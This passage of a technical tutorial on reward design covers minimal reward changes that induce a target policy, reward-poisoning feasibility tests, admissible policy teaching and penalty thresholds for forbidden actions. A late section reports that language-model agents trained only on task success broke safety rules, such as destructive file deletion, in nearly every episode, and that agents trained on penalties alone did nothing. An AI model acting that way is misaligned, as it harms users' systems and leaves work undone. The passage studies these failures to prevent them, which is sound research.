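Minimising the total change suits a designer who finds edits harder to make in proportion to their size, or who has to explain them. It tends to leave most rewards unchanged. In a second grid world, where the target policy walked to the more distant of two goals, Ma and colleagues found that minimising the total changed 12 of 124 rewards. Even a short list of changes can be hard to understand, as the grid world with the single edit shows.

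The Euclidean distance suits a designer who thinks the original reward is roughly right everywhere and would rather change many entries slightly than one entry a lot. Exactly one solution minimizes it, so everyone who runs the program gets the same reward. However, minimizing it changes almost every entry on the relevant routes, and none of the changes means much on its own.

The largest single change is the natural measure when there is a limit on how far any reward may move, for example because points have to stay on a fixed scale. It shows directly whether the target is attainable within the limit. In the park, the path cannot become better than the lawn unless the limit exceeds $1/2.9$, or about 0.345. This measure does not count how many rewards change, so its solutions may include unnecessary changes.

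All three measures count each reward entry once, no matter how often the agent encounters it. Rakhsha and colleagues consider the largest change better suited to an agent that plans once from a finished reward. For an agent that learns over time, they add up the changes it experiences, which can reverse the ranking of the designs.

Whichever measure of reward change the designer minimizes, a policy's score under the new reward may no longer reflect how well it does the original task. In a four-state chain, Banihashem and colleagues made a target policy optimal by a score margin of 0.1, using the smallest Euclidean change to the reward. The target's score changed by 0.53 even though its behaviour stayed the same, while the best policy's original score was only 0.34. A designer who wants to know how well the agent does the task has to keep measuring it with the original reward.

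### How much the change has to cost

A designer can estimate the cost before solving anything. Ma and colleagues define $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ as the most by which any rival action falls short of the condition, which is the rival's lead over the target's action under the original reward plus the margin (or zero, if no action falls short). If the batch contains one record for each of $n$ state–action pairs, then

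$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \lVert\hat R-R\rVert_p\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,n^{1/p}$$

For the lower bound, consider the target action that falls furthest short of its rival, by $\Delta$. To close this gap, the target action must gain at least $\Delta/2$ in value or its rival must lose at least $\Delta/2$. Changing every reward by at most $c$ changes an action value by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, the total when the agent collects the full change at every step forever. So $c \ge \tfrac12(1-\gamma)\Delta$.

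The upper bound comes from raising the value of every target action by $\Delta/2$, lowering the value of every other action by $\Delta/2$, and computing the rewards that produce these values. Each reward changes by at most $\Delta/2$ to adjust its own action's value, plus at most $\gamma\Delta/2$ to offset the change in the next state's value.

Changing an action's reward in every record where it appears produces a larger total and Euclidean change when there are more such records. If the reward changes by 1 in each of a hundred records and no other reward changes, the total change is 100, the Euclidean change is 10, and the largest change is 1.

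Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, start from a margin in score. For each rival action they compute the amount by which its reward would have to fall if the designer changed nothing else in that comparison:

$$\chi_\varepsilon(s,a)=\left[\frac{\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}-\rho^{\pi_\dagger}+\varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right]^+=\left[Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)-Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,\pi_\dagger(s))+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right]^+$$

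Here $[x]^+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The second form follows from the identity between scores and action values, and it separates the required change into two parts. The first is the rival's lead under the original reward, which doesn't depend on how often the agent visits the state. The second is the change needed for the margin, which grows as the neighbour spends less time in the state. If the neighbour spends 1% of its discounted time there, a score margin of 0.05 requires a gap of 5 in action value. This can easily be the largest part of the change, so a designer who gets huge changes from the program should first check the margin in rarely visited states.

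For an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, the bounds are

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\chi_\varepsilon\rVert_\infty\ \le\ \lVert\hat R-R\rVert_p\ \le\ \lVert\chi_\varepsilon\rVert_p$$

The coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the least overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state–action pairs. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the agent's next state is distributed in much the same way whatever it does. Changing later rewards then helps every action about equally, so any preference between actions has to come from the immediate rewards. When $\alpha$ is close to 0, actions can lead to different states, and small changes to later rewards can add up. In the discounted case, when only the rewards change, the general bound of Rakhsha and colleagues reduces to a lower bound of $\tfrac12(1-\gamma+\gamma\alpha)\lVert\chi_0\rVert_\infty$. The upper bound above also holds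 in this case, since lowering each rival action's reward by $\chi_\varepsilon$ gives exactly the margin required.

In the park, $\Delta(0.5)=1.5$. Stating the same requirement at S as a score margin of 0.05 gives $\chi_\varepsilon=1.5$ for the lawn and $\chi_\varepsilon=0$ for turning back, with $\alpha=0$.

| Measure | Lower bound from action values | Lower bound from scores | Least cost | Upper bound from scores | Upper bound from action values |
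|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 0.075 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Euclidean change | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.895 | 1.5 | 2.85 |
| Largest single change | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.517 | 1.5 | 1.425 |

The lower bounds are too loose to be much use here because they allow for an agent that collects a changed reward forever, but the target walker passes each changed reward only once. For the largest single change, the two bounds based on action values differ by a factor of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 199 at 0.99. The upper bounds are more practical because each comes with a design that achieves it.

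### Leaving the target's own rewards alone

The design behind the upper bound from scores is useful in its own right. It keeps the original reward for every action the target takes, and lowers the reward of each rival action by $\chi_\varepsilon(s,a)$:

$$\hat R(s,a)=R(s,a)-\chi_\varepsilon(s,a)$$

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this design changes the rewards least under the restriction, whichever of the measures the designer uses. The value of the target policy doesn't change, so the designer can handle each alternative action separately, without a solver. In the park example, the result is the fine of 1.5 on the lawn.

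The restriction can require a much larger reward change when each entry is counted once. The fine has size 1.5 in every measure, compared with 0.895 for the unrestricted design that minimizes Euclidean size and 0.517 for the one that minimizes the largest single change. Rakhsha and colleagues also found in experiments on the four-state chain that the unrestricted design could need a much smaller change.

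The comparison changes when a reward change counts against the designer each time the agent encounters it. Suppose 1,000 walkers pass through the park and the first 20 cross the lawn before the rest learn to take the path. The fine changes the rewards of those 20 by a total of 30 points. The Euclidean design changes the reward of every walker who complies by $0.534+0.480$, and its total is about 1,005 points. Once everybody keeps to the path, the fine's total stops growing, while the Euclidean design's total keeps growing by about one point per walker.

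Rakhsha and colleagues saw this pattern with a learner that explores less as it gains experience. The average cost per step fell towards zero when the designer left the target policy's rewards unchanged, but the cumulative cost grew in proportion to time when the designer changed them. The average cost falls to zero only if the agent stops deviating from the target policy. In their discounted experiments, a Q-learning agent kept exploring at a small constant rate, and the average cost levelled off above zero.

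This variant doesn't help a designer who can only add reward. For other designers, it has the further advantage that the rewards along the intended route keep their original meaning.

### When a cheap change exists

So far, the designer could set the reward for each action in each state separately. In a large environment, the reward usually comes from a formula with a limited number of adjustable weights, and changing one weight changes many rewards. In the second half of their study, Ma and colleagues give the example of a simulated vehicle that plans with a reward that must be a quadratic function of its position, velocity and steering force. Rewards of that form cannot induce every policy, so they chose a target that was optimal for some quadratic reward. They redirected the vehicle from one destination to another by editing 400 recorded rewards, with a Euclidean change of 0.73 against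 an original size of 112.94. When they minimised the total change instead of the Euclidean change, they altered only 10 of the 400 rewards.

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) give an exact test for whether a small reward change can make an agent follow a target policy in a linear Markov decision process, a broad class of environments. Each action in each state is described by $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$. The reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum of these features, $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h$, and the transition probabilities are linear in them. The agent plays $T$ episodes of fixed length. A change counts as small if its total size over all episodes grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average per episode tends to zero, while the agent follows the target in all but a vanishing share of episodes.

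The test looks for new weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that make the gap $\varepsilon$ in action value as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

- In every state the target visits, its action has to beat every other by at least $\varepsilon$.
- The rewards for the target's own actions in those states stay as they were.
- The length of each weight vector is at most $\sqrt d$, which keeps the rewards bounded.

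This is again a convex program. If the largest gap $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the designer can induce the target in any learner whose average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero, at a cost that grows more slowly than $T$. As in the park example, the designer gives the original reward for compliance and a worse one for deviation. If $\varepsilon^*$ is zero or negative, at least one standard learner with no special defences will settle on the target only if the cost grows in proportion to $T$.

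The difficulty arises because the actions share a feature, as a one-step example shows. Suppose a single feature equals 0.5 for the path and 1 for the lawn, and its weight is 0.8. The rewards are then 0.4 and 0.8. Keeping the path's reward at 0.4 fixes both the weight and the lawn's reward at 0.8, so $\varepsilon^*=-0.4$. The designer can reverse the preference only by making the weight negative. That pushes the path's reward below zero and lowers the reward by more than 0.4 in every episode, including those in which the walker complies. If each action had its own feature, the designer could avoid this by lowering only the lawn's reward.

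Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test outside exactly linear environments by learning approximate linear descriptions of three simulated control tasks. The target behaviours were a two-legged "cheetah" running backwards, a car climbing the opposite hill, and a pendulum held sideways instead of upright. The descriptions varied between training runs, so the test could give different results for the same task. They collected 100 cases of each result, ran each for up to 20,000 episodes, and checked whether the cumulative cost levelled off and whether the agent learned the target behaviour.

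| Task | Predicted cheap: cost levelled off | Predicted cheap: target learned | Predicted resistant: cost did not level off | Predicted resistant: target not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test's positive results were almost always right, but its negative results were less reliable, since the agent learned the target anyway in 7% to 12% of those cases. The theorem applies to the learned linear description, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that it may give no guarantee about the original task. The experiments suggest that the test also works on the original tasks, but they covered only three.

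A negative result means that the target policy can't be induced with an average reward change that shrinks to zero. This would worry someone who pays customers to change their habits, because every increase in reward costs money. A robot's designer can accept a reward that differs from the original at every step, because the robot's rewards aren't payments.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also consider a designer who has to estimate an unknown environment while the agent learns. Under further assumptions about the learner and the data, the cost grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, still slower than $T$. A failed test is less conclusive here, because a different method or more data might succeed. If one exact target requires too large a reward change, the designer can permit several actions in some states and let the program pick the easiest combination. This works only if all the permitted policies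 visit the same states.

### How the method fails

Every version of the program with known transitions relies on the designer's transition model. If the path has one more step than the keeper thought, it is worth 8.1 instead of 9. With the fine of 1.5, the lawn is worth 8.5, so walkers keep crossing the grass. More training won't help, because crossing is optimal under the designed reward. The symptom is an agent that consistently settles on the wrong policy. The keeper can confirm the cause by sending somebody along the target route and comparing the reward they collect with the predicted reward. For an agent that plans from its own estimates, like the one in the study by Ma and colleagues, the transitions that matter are the ones the agent believes in, even if they are wrong.

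When the margin is too small, such as the 0.01 left by a fine of 1.01, the agent switches between policies during training, or several agents trained the same way end up with different policies that score nearly the same. A larger margin fixes this but requires a larger reward change. In the park, near the solutions above, each extra point of margin at S adds 1 to the least total change, about 0.6 to the Euclidean change and about 0.34 to the largest single change.

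Unvisited states cause trouble both in solving the program and in working with recorded data. If the target policy crosses the lawn at S and goes forward at W, neither it nor the neighbour that differs from it at W ever reaches W. No reward can then create a margin between their scores, so the program has no solution. The neighbour test's assumption that every policy visits every state rules this out. With recorded data, the equivalent problem is a state–action pair that never appears in the batch, so the designer has no reward to edit and the agent has nothing to estimate from.

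The second stage is after deployment. A designer can remove the error message by imposing the constraints only in states the target visits, as the test for linear environments does. The agent then behaves correctly from its usual starting point, but the constraints don't determine what it does in other states. The failure stays hidden until something pushes the agent off its route or an episode begins in a new place. Starting some test episodes in the unvisited states will expose the failure, and adding action-value constraints there will fix it, provided the designer knows what the agent should do in those states.

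## Ruling out unacceptable actions while leaving the policy open

A designer may want to rule out certain actions without prescribing a whole policy. Banihashem and colleagues call this admissible policy teaching. The designer lists the permitted actions in each state, and the agent may adopt any policy that takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. The smallest reward change that achieves this is never larger than the change needed to induce a particular admissible policy, because inducing that policy would also achieve it. But the smallest change is much harder to find.

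### What the designer asks for

The agent in this problem plans with the designed reward $\hat R$ and settles on a deterministic policy, one with a single action per state. It may pick any policy whose score under $\hat R$ is less than $\varepsilon$ below the best. Let $N_\varepsilon(\hat R)$ be the set of these near-optimal policies and $\Pi^{\text{adm}}$ the set of admissible ones. The designer solves

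$$\min_{\hat R}\ \Big[\lVert\hat R-R\rVert_2-\lambda\min_{\pi\in N_\varepsilon(\hat R)}\rho^{\pi,R}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad N_\varepsilon(\hat R)\subseteq\Pi^{\text{adm}}$$

The first term is the Euclidean size of the reward change. The second is a weight $\lambda\ge 0$ times the agent's score under the original reward, which measures how well the agent does the task. At a discount factor of 0.9, a score of 1 corresponds to a total discounted reward of 10, so with $\lambda=1$ the designer will accept one more unit of reward change to gain 10 points of discounted reward. With $\lambda=0$, only the size of the change matters.

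The designer cannot control which near-optimal policy the agent picks, so the inner minimum uses the one that does worst at the original task. In the park, take $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\lambda=1$. With a bonus of 1.5 on the path, the only near-optimal policy is path then forward, which scores 0.9 under the original reward, so the objective is $1.5-0.9=0.6$. With a bonus of 2, path then forward scores 1.1 under the designed reward and circling scores about 1.05, so both are near-optimal. Both keep off the lawn, so the bonus satisfies the constraint. But the circling walker never arrives and scores 0 under the original reward, so the objective is $2-0=2$. The Euclidean design from the previous section, which changes the reward by 0.895, lowers the objective to about zero, and no other design does better if the finished state's reward stays fixed.

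A policy that is exactly $\varepsilon$ worse than the best does not count as near-optimal, so a bonus of exactly 1.5 is enough. Banihashem and colleagues use this convention to prove that a best reward exists whenever at least one policy is admissible.

### Why an open policy is harder to teach

The designer can easily find a suitable reward by picking any admissible policy and using Zhang and Parkes's scheme, which adds reward only for actions that match the policy, in amounts large enough to create the margin. Finding the smallest suitable change to the reward is hard.

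If the list permits one action per state, the target policy must beat each of its rivals, and these inequalities together give the convex program of the previous section. If the list permits several actions, at least one admissible policy must beat every inadmissible policy by $\varepsilon$. The problem is then no longer convex, because different reward designs can satisfy the requirement through different admissible policies. Suppose there is one state, with a forbidden action worth 10, two permitted actions worth 6 each, and a margin of 1. Raising either permitted action to 11 works. But halfway between these two designs, both permitted actions are worth 8.5, so the agent takes the forbidden one.

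The suitable rewards therefore form a collection of convex regions, one for each admissible policy that could be optimal. A designer could solve a convex program for each admissible policy, but twenty states with two permitted actions each give over a million policies, and every additional such state doubles the number.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that no shortcut works in general. For any constant $p$ between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to tell apart problems that need a reward change of at most $\xi$ from problems that need more than

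$$\xi\cdot\sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}}$$

So unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a change within this factor of the smallest one. For 100 states and 4 actions, the factor approaches 20 as $p$ approaches 0. The result holds even with $\lambda=0$, and for any fixed $\varepsilon$ and non-zero discount factor. It concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so a particular park may still be easy to solve.

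The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem. Given $3k$ items and a list of triples, the task is to decide whether some $k$ of the triples together contain every item exactly once. For the items 1 to 6 and the triples {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the first and last triples do.

Banihashem and colleagues turn the puzzle into a reward design problem by creating a state for each item and a later state for each triple. From an item's state, the agent can take a forbidden action or move to any triple that contains the item. Under the original reward, the permitted moves don't beat the forbidden action by the required margin. Raising the reward at a triple's state by 1 gives all three of its items a permitted move that does.

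Another state stops the designer from raising the reward of every triple. Its forbidden action leads to a triple chosen at random, so the action's value becomes too high once the raises add up to much more than $k$. The designer therefore has to fix $3k$ item states with about $k$ raises of 1, which is possible only if $k$ triples cover all the items. If such a cover exists, the Euclidean change is $\sqrt k$, or about 1.41 in the example. Otherwise, the designer must change rewards in other states, and the construction contains so many copies of those states that the change becomes far larger.

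### Committing to one admissible policy

Banihashem and colleagues replace the problem with a more manageable one, the surrogate. The designer chooses an admissible policy $\pi$ together with the reward, and every near-optimal policy has to agree with $\pi$ in the states that $\pi$ visits. All near-optimal policies then behave identically, so the objective no longer needs a worst case:

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi^{\text{adm}},\,\hat R}\ \lVert\hat R-R\rVert_2-\lambda\,\rho^{\pi,R}$$

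Every reward that satisfies the surrogate's constraint also satisfies the original one. The reverse is not true, because the surrogate requires a margin even between two permitted actions. Suppose two permitted actions are worth 10 each, a forbidden one is worth 4, and the margin is 1. The original problem requires no change to these values, but under the surrogate the designer has to raise one permitted action to 10.5 and lower the other to 9.5, a change of about 0.71 in Euclidean norm.

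This extra cost has a limit. Let $\mu_{\min}$ be the smallest positive occupancy that any deterministic policy has in any state. The surrogate's best reward, judged by the original objective, is worse than the true best by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\,|A|}$$

To see why, take the best reward for the original problem and an optimal policy under it. In each state that policy visits, lower the reward of every alternative action by $\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}$. A policy that deviates in any of these states, even the least visited, then loses at least $\varepsilon$ in score. There are at most $|S||A|$ of these reductions, which gives the square root. In the one-state example, the limit is $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73. In the park, with a score margin of 0.05, the limit is 1.36. That is more than the cost of the best design, although the actual error is zero.

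The surrogate is just as hard to approximate, but it separates choosing a policy from inducing it, and the second problem is convex or nearly convex.

Banihashem and colleagues also had to fix the method for inducing a policy, because the earlier program can fail when a policy never reaches some state. They impose margins only in states that the target policy visits, and assume the agent would act optimally in all other states. In each visited state, the target action's value must exceed that of any other action by $\varepsilon$ divided by the lowest occupancy a deviating policy could have in that state. The resulting reward may not minimize the design objective, but it exceeds the minimum by at most the Euclidean norm of the margins.

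The earlier program had no solution for a target that crosses the lawn at S and goes forward at W. In the repaired version, only S matters. Crossing is worth 10 and taking the path is worth at most 9, so the gap of 1 already exceeds the required 0.5 and no reward has to change.

### When actions do not affect what comes next

The problem is no longer hard in environments where every action in a state leads to the same next-state probabilities. For example, a clerk may decide how to handle each form without affecting which form arrives next. The agent only has to compare immediate rewards, and the designer can treat each state separately. There may still be exponentially many admissible policies, so their number alone does not make the problem hard. In the puzzle construction, the problem is hard because different states lead to the same later rewards.

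In each state, inducing the permitted action with the highest original reward requires the smallest change to the rewards. If a designed reward induced a worse permitted action, swapping the designed rewards of the two actions would induce the better one and stay at least as close to the original. The better action also gives the best original score, so the designer faces no trade-off and $\lambda$ makes no difference.

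Let $a^*$ be the best permitted action in state $s$, and $\mu(s)$ the occupancy of $s$, which is now the same for every policy. The designer finds the threshold $x_s$ that solves

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\big[R(s,a)-x_s\big]^+=x_s+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}-R(s,a^*)$$

The best design lowers every other action worth more than $x_s$ to $x_s$ and moves $a^*$ to $x_s+\varepsilon/\mu(s)$. The left side is the total decrease and the right side is the increase, so this design raises the permitted action by as much as it lowers the others combined.

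Suppose there is one state, with two forbidden actions worth 10 and 8, one permitted action worth 6, and a margin of 1. The equation becomes $(10-x)+(8-x)=x+1-6$, so $x=23/3\approx7.67$.

| Design | First forbidden action | Second forbidden action | Permitted action | Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 10 | 8 | 6 | – |
| Closed form | 7.67 | 7.67 | 8.67 | 3.56 |
| Raise the permitted action only | 10 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
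| Lower the forbidden actions only | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.83 |

If the second forbidden action had a reward of 7, it would fall below the new threshold of 7.5, and the designer would leave that reward unchanged. Occupancy matters more, because if the agent spends only a tenth of its discounted time in this state, a score margin of 1 requires a gap of 10 between the rewards. The permitted action's reward then has to rise to 14.67, and the cost triples to about 10.7.

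### Two bounds for the general case

When actions affect transitions, there is no such formula, but a designer can bound the cost using two quantities that can be computed efficiently. Let $\Phi$ be the size of the reward change in the best surrogate solution plus $\lambda$ times how much lower its policy scores than the best unrestricted policy.

The first quantity, $\Delta_\rho$, is the difference in original score between the best unrestricted policy and the best admissible one. Writing $E$ for the surrogate's error limit, $\varepsilon\sqrt{|S||A|}/\mu_{\min}$, Banihashem and colleagues prove that

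$$\Big(\lambda+\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\Delta_\rho\ \le\ \Phi\ \le\ \Big(\lambda+\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\Big)\Delta_\rho+E$$

The second quantity comes from action values. Under the original reward, each permitted action has an optimality gap relative to the best unrestricted policy. For an admissible policy, take the largest gap among the actions it uses in states it visits. $\Delta_Q$ is the smallest value of this largest gap over all admissible policies, and

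$$\Big(\lambda\mu_{\min}+\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big)\Delta_Q\ \le\ \Phi\ \le\ \big(\lambda+\sqrt{|S|}\big)\Delta_Q+E$$

Both upper bounds use the same reward design. The designer raises the reward of each action that the chosen policy uses by that action's optimality gap, which makes the action exactly as good as the best one in that state. Each state keeps the value it had under the original optimal policy, so raising a reward in one state does not change how actions compare in another. The designer then lowers the rewards of the other actions to create the margin. The first upper bound becomes loose when some states are rarely visited, and the second when there are many states.

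For the park, $\Delta_\rho=0.1$ and $\Delta_Q=1$ when $\lambda=1$ and the score margin is 0.05. The first pair of bounds puts $\Phi$ between 0.105 and 2.57, and the second puts it between 0.14 and 4.09. The actual value is about 0.995 when the finished state's reward is fixed.

An algorithm called QGreedy computes $\Delta_Q$ and a policy that attains it:

1. For each state, find the permitted action with the smallest gap.
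2. Find the state where this smallest gap is largest, and record the gap and the current policy.
3. Remove that state, along with every action that might lead to it. If this leaves another state with no permitted action, remove that state too, and repeat.
4. Go back to step 1 with what remains. Stop when a possible starting state has gone, and return the policy with the smallest recorded gap.

The third step handles the possibility that the agent can avoid a costly state altogether. The weakness of the method is that it looks only at the largest single loss and ignores how often the agent incurs it. In the park, taking the path loses one point of value, and so does turning back at W. A walker who circles forever therefore has the same largest loss as one who arrives. (QGreedy still gets the park right, because going forward has the smaller gap at W.)

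### Searching for a policy that is cheap to induce

The practical algorithm, Constrain&Optimize, is a local search. It starts from the best admissible policy and looks for changes that improve the surrogate's objective:

1. Find the admissible policy with the highest original score, and estimate the cost of inducing it.
2. List the states the current policy visits, starting with the one where its action has the largest optimality gap. A large gap suggests that the action is expensive to induce.
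3. In the first state on the list, forbid the current action as well. Find the highest-scoring policy that remains, and estimate the cost of inducing it.
4. If the new policy has a lower objective (cost minus $\lambda$ times score), adopt it, keep the new prohibition and return to step 2. Otherwise, lift the prohibition and try the next state.
5. When no state on the list gives an improvement, return the reward that induces the current policy.

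Each accepted step forbids one more action in one state, so the search must end. It starts from the solution that induces the best admissible policy and accepts only improvements, so its objective is never worse than that solution's. But it can stop too early if the objective improves only when two actions change together.

Banihashem and colleagues tested the search in three small navigation environments, with a discount factor of 0.9, $\lambda=1$ and a score margin of 0.1. Reaching a goal earns a reward and sends the agent back to the start.

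In the cliff environment, reaching the goal gives a reward of 20 and every other action gives a reward of −1. The best unrestricted route runs along the cliff's edge, but the designer forbids all moves into cells there because the agent's model of the world might be wrong in those cells.

The action hacking environment has three goals, with rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and every step that doesn't reach a goal has a reward of −1. The designer forbids the action that leads to the 50-point goal, fearing that somebody could tamper with it once the agent is in use. In the cell next to the start, an agent that tries to move right moves up instead with probability 0.2.

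The grass and mud environment resembles the keeper's park. Reaching either of its two goals gives a reward of 50. Stepping on any of its four grass cells gives 10, the mud cell gives −2, and ordinary cells give −1. The designer forbids stepping on the grass.

The table gives the surrogate's objective, where lower is better.

| Policy the designer induces | Cliff | Action hacking | Grass and mud |
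|---|---|---|---|
| Best unrestricted policy (inadmissible) | 0.27 | −2.04 | −9.54 |
| Best admissible policy | 1.59 | 14.96 | 9.46 |
| Policy found by QGreedy | 3.93 | 5.00 | 17.26 |
| Policy found by the local search | 1.59 | 3.82 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the search keeps the best admissible policy, which takes a longer route away from the edge. QGreedy's policy moves back and forth between the start and the cell below it. It never takes a forbidden action, but it never reaches the goal either, which is the same fault as the circling walker's.

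In the other two environments, the search chooses a policy with a lower task score because it requires a smaller change to the reward. In the grass and mud environment, the best admissible policy walks around the grass to the same goal as the unrestricted policy. The search instead sends the agent to the other goal, which yields less reward along the way but requires a smaller reward change. With action hacking, it sends the agent to the 5-point goal instead of the 10-point one. The objective falls by 11.14 despite the lower score, so the reward change must shrink by more than 11.14.

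A simpler version of the hacking problem shows where such a reduction comes from. Suppose there is no discounting or margin, and going left earns 5 points. Going right earns 10 points with probability 0.8 and otherwise leads to a door with 50 points behind it. The agent must not open the door, and it earns nothing if it walks away.

- The best admissible policy goes right and walks away from the door, for an expected reward of 8. To induce it, the designer has to make walking away as good as collecting 50 points, which takes a Euclidean change of about 35.4.
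- Going left earns only 5, but the agent never meets the door. The designer has to make left as good as going right and opening the door when it appears, which is worth $0.8\times10+0.2\times50=18$. Closing this gap of 13 takes a change of only about 7.9.

The temptation counts in full if the agent has to face it, but only a fifth as much if the agent merely might have faced it. Going left scores better on the objective unless the designer values each point of expected reward at more than about 9 units of reward change. A designer who cares mainly about the task should therefore set $\lambda$ high.

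If the agent goes left, there is the usual risk that its actions are constrained only in the states it visits, so an agent that somehow ended up at the door would still open it. If that could happen, the designer should include the door among the starting states, even if only with a small probability.

Banihashem and colleagues repeated the experiments with other values of $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$, and the search consistently reached a better objective value than QGreedy or the best admissible policy. A larger margin worsened the results of the search and QGreedy less than those of the best admissible policy, because both methods account for the cost of inducing a policy. These comparisons show that the search improves on two simple alternatives in small grids, but they don't include the true optimum, so how close the search comes to it is unknown.

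### Larger environments, unknown models and learning agents

The search requires a set of states small enough to list in a table and solve repeatedly, transition probabilities that are known exactly, and an agent that plans with the finished reward before it acts. Banihashem and colleagues say the main next step is to extend the approach to larger environments, where the designer has to approximate values from features of the state.

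The test for linear environments by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues is a step in this direction, but it can handle several permitted actions per state only if all the permitted policies visit the same states. Otherwise, a reward that works for one policy may make a second permitted policy look better at the start. The agent then follows the second policy into a state where the designer had no reason to constrain it, and may do something forbidden there. To prevent this, the designer has to go back to the exponential list and test each policy separately.

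Other researchers leave the task's rewards alone and add a penalty for whatever is forbidden, as the keeper does with a fine. This may not be the smallest change to the rewards, but they only have to work out how large the penalty must be.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives an answer for forbidden states. Suppose that an agent which enters such a state stays there and receives $-C$ at every step. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an unsafe action leads to a forbidden state within $H$ steps. At best, an unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and $-C$ from then on. A safe action earns at least $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is certain to be better if

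$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty has to exceed about 7 when disaster follows within 5 steps, and about 72 when it can take 20. Discounting shrinks a distant penalty, so the designer has to make it larger. The designer can calculate the threshold from these few numbers, without searching over policies.

In a random environment the agent may be unable to avoid every accident. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that makes the agent minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state. They consider tasks without discounting that end in either a safe or an unsafe state. Their penalty depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to finish, over all starting points and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability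 $C$ (no relation to the penalty above) measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, and is 1 in a deterministic task. Optimal policies are as safe as possible if the reward for an unsafe ending is below both $R_{\min}$ and

$$-(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

For rewards between −1 and 0, a diameter of 20 and a controllability of 0.5, the reward for an unsafe ending must be below −40. Knowing the threshold is useful because Nangue Tasse and colleagues found, in a grid with lava, that penalties much larger than necessary slowed learning.

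Computing $D$ and $C$ exactly would require a complete model. The algorithm instead tracks the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. It works with any learner that estimates state values. In tests, a simulated robot learned to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, whereas robots trained with the standard methods used for comparison, including two designed for safety constraints, often hit them. The estimate assumes a controllability of 1, so in a random environment the penalty may start too low and grow only as the agent has accidents.

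Even the right penalty may not eliminate forbidden actions if the agent chooses at random. Many standard learners receive a bonus for varying their choices (entropy regularization), so their best policy gives every action some probability, with better actions more likely. If a forbidden action is worth 5 less than the only alternative, and the weight on variety (the temperature) is 1, the agent still takes the forbidden action about 0.7% of the time. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that in finite deterministic environments no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly, although a large enough penalty comes as close as the designer likes. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is one the constrained agent would also favour. A designer can therefore train with entropy regularization and then deploy a policy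 that takes only the most likely actions.

Varying its actions can even help an agent cope with noise. Massiani and colleagues found that, in a grid with a cliff, agents trained at higher temperatures kept further from the edge, because states near it offer fewer safe actions. These agents took longer to reach the goal but coped better when noise disturbed their actions.

Penalties can also be used for agents whose transition table nobody can write down. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trains language-model agents with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for each forbidden action that a simple program can detect, such as deleting files destructively or acting before a required check. The rules in this study don't determine whether the task succeeds, so a reward for success alone gives the agent no reason to follow them. On simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, agents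 trained only on success broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the penalties, nearly every episode was free of violations, and task success remained high.

They also tested the penalty on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real shell commands. It reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Agents completed about a tenth of the tasks whether or not they were trained with the penalty, but those trained with it took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop in harmful actions did not come from doing less.

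When Li and Shi trained with the penalty alone, the agents' task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Admissible policy teaching has the same weakness at $\lambda=0$, where a policy that achieves nothing is acceptable if inducing it requires little change to the reward. Li and Shi avoided this problem by keeping the reward for success, adding a small reward for the compliant action, and starting with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Without the added reward and the demonstrations, the agents did not reliably become both compliant and successful.

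Li and Shi's evidence is experimental and does not guarantee that every near-optimal policy obeys the rules. The TerminalBench result also comes from a small model that rarely completes the tasks, and a more capable one might find harmful shortcuts that the checking program does not recognise. Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand, just as the keeper has to list the forbidden actions, and they leave open the problem of finding such rules automatically.

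## Paying an agent that has preferences of its own

A designer who has to pay the agent can add to the agent's existing reward but cannot reduce it, and the additions come out of a budget.

### The cheapest payments for a chosen policy

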